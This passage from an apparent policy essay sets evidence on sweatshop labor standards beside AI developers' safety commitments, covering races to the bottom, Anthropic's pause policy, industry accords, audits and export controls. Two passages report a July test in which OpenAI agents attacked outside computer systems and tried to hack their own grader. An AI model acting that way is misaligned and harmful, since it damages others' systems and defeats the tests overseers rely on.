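In *The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health* (2018), Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon tested the argument that sweatshop jobs are poor people's best option. They worked with five Ethiopian employers, some of them commercial farms, that had more qualified applicants than jobs. They randomly divided nearly 1,000 applicants into three groups. One group got a job offer, another got about $300 and business training, and the third got neither.

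After a year, the people with job offers earned little more than those without. The jobs provided more hours than informal work did, but not better pay. About a third of those who took a job quit in the first month, and 77 percent had left within the year. The rate of serious health problems rose by about one percentage point for every month a person spent in industrial work. The people who received money and training earned 33 percent more than the group that got nothing.

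None of these differences lasted. When Blattman, Dercon and Simon Franklin returned after five years, the three groups had nearly the same incomes, occupations and health. Many grant recipients had closed their businesses, and the harm from factory work had faded as workers left those jobs.

Because the study used a lottery, it is good evidence of how one job offer affected these applicants. It doesn't test Krugman's claim that growing factories eventually raise wages for everyone. The applicants who got nothing lived in the same towns and would have shared in any such increase, so comparing the groups would not show it.

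### Will shoppers pay for better conditions?

If retailers can charge more for goods made under decent conditions, factories needn't lose orders by improving conditions. Michael Hiscox and Nicholas Smyth tested this at ABC Carpet & Home, a New York department store, in *Is There Consumer Demand for Improved Labor Standards?* They labeled some towels and candles as made under good labor standards and compared their sales with those of similar unlabeled products. Sales of the labeled products rose. When the store then raised their prices by 10 and later 20 percent, sales rose further.

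These purchases are better evidence than surveys, in which shoppers often claim that they would pay more. But sales don't normally rise when the price does, so some customers may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality. The store was also expensive, and its customers may have cared more about such labels than most people do. A safe building adds only 2 percent to the $5.00 factory price of the shirt in the earlier example, far less than the increase these shoppers accepted. The experiment doesn't show that customers of a discount chain such as KiK would pay the extra, or that a retailer would pass the money on to the factory.

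### Where the results agree

The table leaves out the wage estimates that Bossavie and colleagues later replaced.

| Study | Pay and conditions | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Bossavie and colleagues, Bangladesh | Conditions improved; pay rose about 10% | A short dip, according to their 2020 version |
| Grier and colleagues, Bangladesh | – | 28.3% fewer than in the synthetic control |
| Harrison and Scorse, Indonesia | Pay rose considerably | No significant change |
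| Makioka, Indonesia | – | Fewer at multinationals |
| Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues, Costa Rica | Low-paid workers' pay rose | Fewer at affected suppliers |
| Boudreau, Bangladesh | Compliance improved; pay hardly changed | Hardly changed |

Foreign pressure usually helped the workers who kept their jobs. This weakens a common argument against standards, that employers will pay for better conditions by cutting wages. Employers in a competitive labor market would be expected to do so, since a safer job attracts applicants at lower pay. Nagashima attributes the result in Bangladesh to monopsony, or employers' power to hold wages down. If factories had been paying less than the work was worth, they could afford to improve both wages and conditions.

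The findings on jobs vary much more. Most of the studies that found losses examined broad, expensive demands, and the clearest finding of no loss comes from Boudreau's study of inexpensive committees. This supports Krugman and Powell's premise that higher costs can reduce employment, but not their fear that standards would stop an export industry from growing. Bangladesh's exports kept increasing under the strictest private inspections the industry had undergone.

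The harm from losing a factory job depends on where the job is. In Ethiopia, people who won a factory job soon left it and were no worse off, which weakens the claim that such jobs are far better than the alternatives. Bangladeshi women had more to lose, since garment work had paid them much better than their other options before 2013. In *Manufacturing Growth and the Lives of Bangladeshi Women*, Heath and Mobarak (2014) found that girls who lived near garment factories stayed in school longer and married later. Once women in a village had begun factory work, an eight-year-old girl there was 13 percentage points more likely to be in school than a similar girl in a village too far from the factories. Some of this gap may have other causes, because factory owners don't choose locations at random, but a slowdown in hiring could well have hurt girls who never worked in a factory.

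It is doubtful that newcomers know what conditions they are accepting when they take a factory job. A 2009 survey of 991 garment workers outside Dhaka found that migrants from the countryside worked in factories with higher wages but worse conditions than local people did. The migrants moved to better factories as they gained experience. Heath and her coauthors conclude that migrants start out knowing less about conditions. If so, their first job is a poor guide to what they prefer. In 2024 she and two colleagues were testing a printed "report card" that tells workers how conditions compare at different factories, a remedy that does not ban any jobs.

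## What the record implies for safety standards among AI developers

An AI developer faces much the same choice as a country in the shirt example. If it spends two more months testing a new model, or delays the release because of what the tests found, its customers may go to a competitor that didn't wait. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while they were at OpenAI.

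Askell and colleagues assume that the first company to develop a system earns the most. If one company speeds up by cutting its safety work, the others expect to fall behind and cut theirs too. All of them end up in about the same positions as before, but with more dangerous systems. The argument fails if being first is worth little. Askell and colleagues admit this is possible, since a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research. Drug companies also gain by being early, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety, probably because regulators, courts and customers make them pay for much of the harm they cause.

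Cooperation is easier when companies trust each other, gain a lot if everyone cooperates and lose a lot if nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by cheating. The last two conditions are missing from the shirt example.

### A promise to pause, and a delay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a safety policy in 2023 that set required safeguards for each level of capability. It promised to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the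 weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic's explanation is unusually direct testimony that competition weakened a standard, but a company that simply wanted more freedom could have given the same explanation. The standard was a promise about future models, so dropping it doesn't show that Anthropic tested any particular model less.

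Nine months later the company slowed down anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it had postponed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 percent that day, though they were recovering from a fall the week before.

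OpenAI had also delayed its work recently. One company's delay may make it easier for another to delay, in which case their standards are complements, or both companies may have been reacting to the same events. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked outside computer systems during a test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives this attack as one of his two reasons for wanting slower progress, though he says no incident caused the six-week delay. The studies of countries' labor scores had the same difficulty separating imitation from a common cause.

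Amodei also wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) points out that Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own. If Amodei means both numbers, the gap between 14 and 60 days is a rough measure of regulatory chill, because it shows how much longer he would wait if competitors had to wait too. But asking for a law is easy, and Anthropic describes the 14 days as a first small step.

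### Promises without penalties

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking or help with chemical weapons. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor is to check it again, and independent board members are to review the results. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the accord has no penalties or supervising agency and doesn't settle who the auditors will be or what they must test.

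The companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 but have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their internal controls, so the auditors may start work before there is a standard to check against. The AI companies could also miss these dates and set new ones, as the chocolate companies did.

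But unlike the chocolate companies, which signed their protocol to avoid a law, Anthropic signed the accord and is asking for a law. Its position resembles that of the Belgian match manufacturers who requested a ban as soon as other countries had one. The accord may also gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, is investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that advertised an outside audit and never held one might be accused of deceiving its customers.

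Some voluntary promises have already led to laws. GovAI says company policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU. Tam's *United States*, a summary of the American rules, reports that California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents since January 2026, and that New York's law takes effect in January 2027. But a duty to publish a framework doesn't determine how strict it must be. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July. Some of those changes may have been improvements, but an outsider would have to compare all five versions to find out.

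### Who chooses the evaluator

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. How strict they are will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors, as it does in factories. Strict auditors have even more to lose here than in factories because there are so few developers. An auditing firm with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income if one leaves. A state could avoid this problem by charging every developer a fee and assigning the auditors itself, much as researchers did with pollution audits in Gujarat.

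Amodei proposes that developers give outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, lasting, employee-like access. Evaluators could then watch how a company trains a model as well as test the finished product, which is far more than most factory auditors see. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic could end its arrangement, since it presents its voluntary measures as experiments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

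Employees could also report violations between inspections, as tomato pickers do in the Fair Food Program. Connecticut's AI law protects whistleblowers and requires internal channels for reporting risks. Engineers who see a skipped test are better placed to report it than an auditor who comes once a year, if they can do so without losing their jobs.

An honest audit may still test the wrong thing. Garment inspectors could use much the same checklist for years, but a test designed for a chatbot is of little use in assessing a system that can break into computers. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, warn that a certificate can fail because a company doesn't do what it promises or because the program doesn't achieve its goals. They suggest relying on criteria that last, such as ethics training for developers, and revising the technical criteria as AI changes.

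### Access to markets and chips

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly sales and can restrict a model or order it off the European market. The rules cover any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is based. A developer therefore can't escape them by moving its headquarters, just as a shipowner can't escape port inspections by changing flags.

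The penalty also falls on the company that broke the rule, whereas a fine in the Guatemala case would have fallen on the government. Nobody knows yet how far the Commission will go against large American companies. The Commission kept Myanmar's trade preference despite the forced labor there.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using market access to enforce standards worldwide. A new international organization would certify countries, rather than companies, if their laws met a common minimum and they could enforce it. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries advanced chips. A country would have to adopt these restrictions to be certified.

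That last condition is meant to solve a problem that weakened the ILO. When the ILO asked its members to review their dealings with Myanmar, each could leave it to others to act. Under the proposal, a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the system could unravel if a few large markets left. Testing whether a country can enforce its rules would also avoid a weakness of the American forced-labor tariffs, which reward governments for passing a ban whether or not they stop any goods.

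The import ban would be hard to apply. Suppose a shirt factory in Vietnam plans its production with software built on an uncertified model. Nothing in the shirt would reveal this, so customs officers would need records from every supplier, or would have to presume a violation, as they do for goods from Xinjiang. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and few companies can make the advanced ones. Trager and colleagues suggest licensing data centers with more than about 1,000 such chips and recording who owns them. Amodei supports three bills to tighten American export controls, including one on tracking Nvidia's chips abroad. In early December, lawmakers were still negotiating over whether to add the three bills to a defense bill.

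### Where development or use could move

Askell and colleagues warned that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so countries could compete for them by weakening their rules. Rules tied to sales or chips reduce that danger, but AI work can also fall outside a standard without leaving the country.

- **Internal use.** A rule that applies when a company releases a model doesn't cover the months when its own staff use it. Amodei wants a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally.
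- **Military use.** The EU AI Act exempts systems made only for military, defense or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exemptions in many other places. Trager and colleagues also leave military AI out of their proposal.
- **Copies.** Running a model takes far less computing power than building one. If someone steals a model or its developer publishes it, people can use it where no standard applies.
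- **Separate versions.** A developer could sell Europeans a carefully tested model and everyone else a less careful one, much as solar panel makers set up separate supply chains for Americans.

The garment industry's closest equivalent to AI developers' internal use of their own models is subcontracting to unregistered workshops that auditors never visit. But a government knows where the leading AI developers are, so it could cover internal use just by including it in the rule.

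### Few producers, but harder inspections

Because there are only a handful of leading developers, a government can ask each what it would accept, as Britain did with its match manufacturers. But an agreement among a few large competitors can look like a cartel. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Askell and colleagues partly answer this worry by pointing out that companies can agree on a minimum of safety work and still compete on everything else.

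The dangers of an AI model are also harder to see than the cracks in Rana Plaza. Even experts can't reliably predict how a large model will behave in situations they haven't tested, and the tests themselves may be unreliable because a model, unlike a building, can interfere with them. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program that graded their performance.

Another difference is that unsafe factories mostly endanger the people inside, who can complain, organize or refuse to enter if the law or a contract protects them. An AI system that helps someone attack a hospital's computers harms people who never bought it and may not know it exists. They have no union to sign an agreement on their behalf, so governments have more reason to act for them.

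The harm may also depend more on the worst developer than on the average one. Suppose there are ten developers. A careless one has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year, and a careful one has a 1 percent chance. The table compares them with ten garment factories of equal size.

| How many follow the standard | Workers in safe buildings | Chance of at least one AI disaster in a year |
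|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 89% |
| Nine of ten | 90% | 27% |
| All ten | 100% | 10% |

If nine of the ten factories comply, 90 percent of the workers are safe, which most labor campaigners would call a success, but if nine of the ten developers comply, everyone still faces almost three times the risk they would face with full compliance. These chances are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But if the risk works this way, an agreement that leaves out one capable developer is much less useful than its membership suggests, and average compliance scores like those Better Work publishes would be a poor guide to safety. Amodei uses a version of this argument to support mandatory rules.

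### Who would pay for caution

The main moral objection to labor standards is that they may take away jobs that poor people have chosen. This objection applies less well to AI safety standards, because most of the people at risk from AI didn't accept the danger in return for a wage. Zwolinski's argument from choice therefore does little to justify a developer skipping safety tests.

Caution still harms people if it delays something valuable. Amodei, who believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the medicine, even a delay of a few months would lead to preventable deaths. Those deaths have to be weighed against the chance of a disaster, and there is no good estimate of either.

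Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, a poor country without trained regulators might fail to get certified. Its exporters would then lose customers under the import ban because of software they bought from someone else. To prevent this, the proposal would let the international organization monitor companies for governments that want help, and would share safe AI technology with those governments. Without that help, the ban could become the kind of protectionism that developing countries feared when the WTO debated labor clauses.

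### Binding floors, entrenched companies and foreign rivals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) bases his case for a law partly on competition. He believes that good practices can spread as companies compete for staff and customers, but that a race to the bottom is also real. Under his proposal, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. A federal law would set a minimum, and states could demand more. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California has published its own recommendations for safety standards and emergency powers.

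Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström compares the companies to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car rather than slow down. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate us from a dangerous one, in which case six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that competition to be the most responsible company helps much when even the best company's safeguards are inadequate.

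Others fear that safety rules would protect the companies asking for them. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that corporations could use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat". A $5 million audit would take 0.01 percent of a company's annual sales if it sells $50 billion a year, but 10 percent if it sells $50 million. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which would remove much of this burden until they try to catch up with the larger ones. A fair test is whether a new competitor can meet the standard and then sell freely. Britain's match ban passed that test because foreign manufacturers could still sell safe matches there.

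*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the industry accord "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation. Some of the resistance to binding limits comes from concern that the United States could lose its lead to China. Amodei shares that concern, which is partly why he rejects a complete halt.

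How much a waiting period would hurt American companies depends on the size of their lead. If they are eight months ahead and must wait 90 days with each new generation of models, then in the worst case two waits would set them back six months and a third would put them behind. The real loss would be smaller, since they could keep working with their older models during each wait. Export controls on chips could also slow their rivals, which is why Amodei wants them alongside the waiting period. These controls would protect American developers from being undercut, as the import ban protected British matchmakers, but they would not affect chips that China makes for itself.
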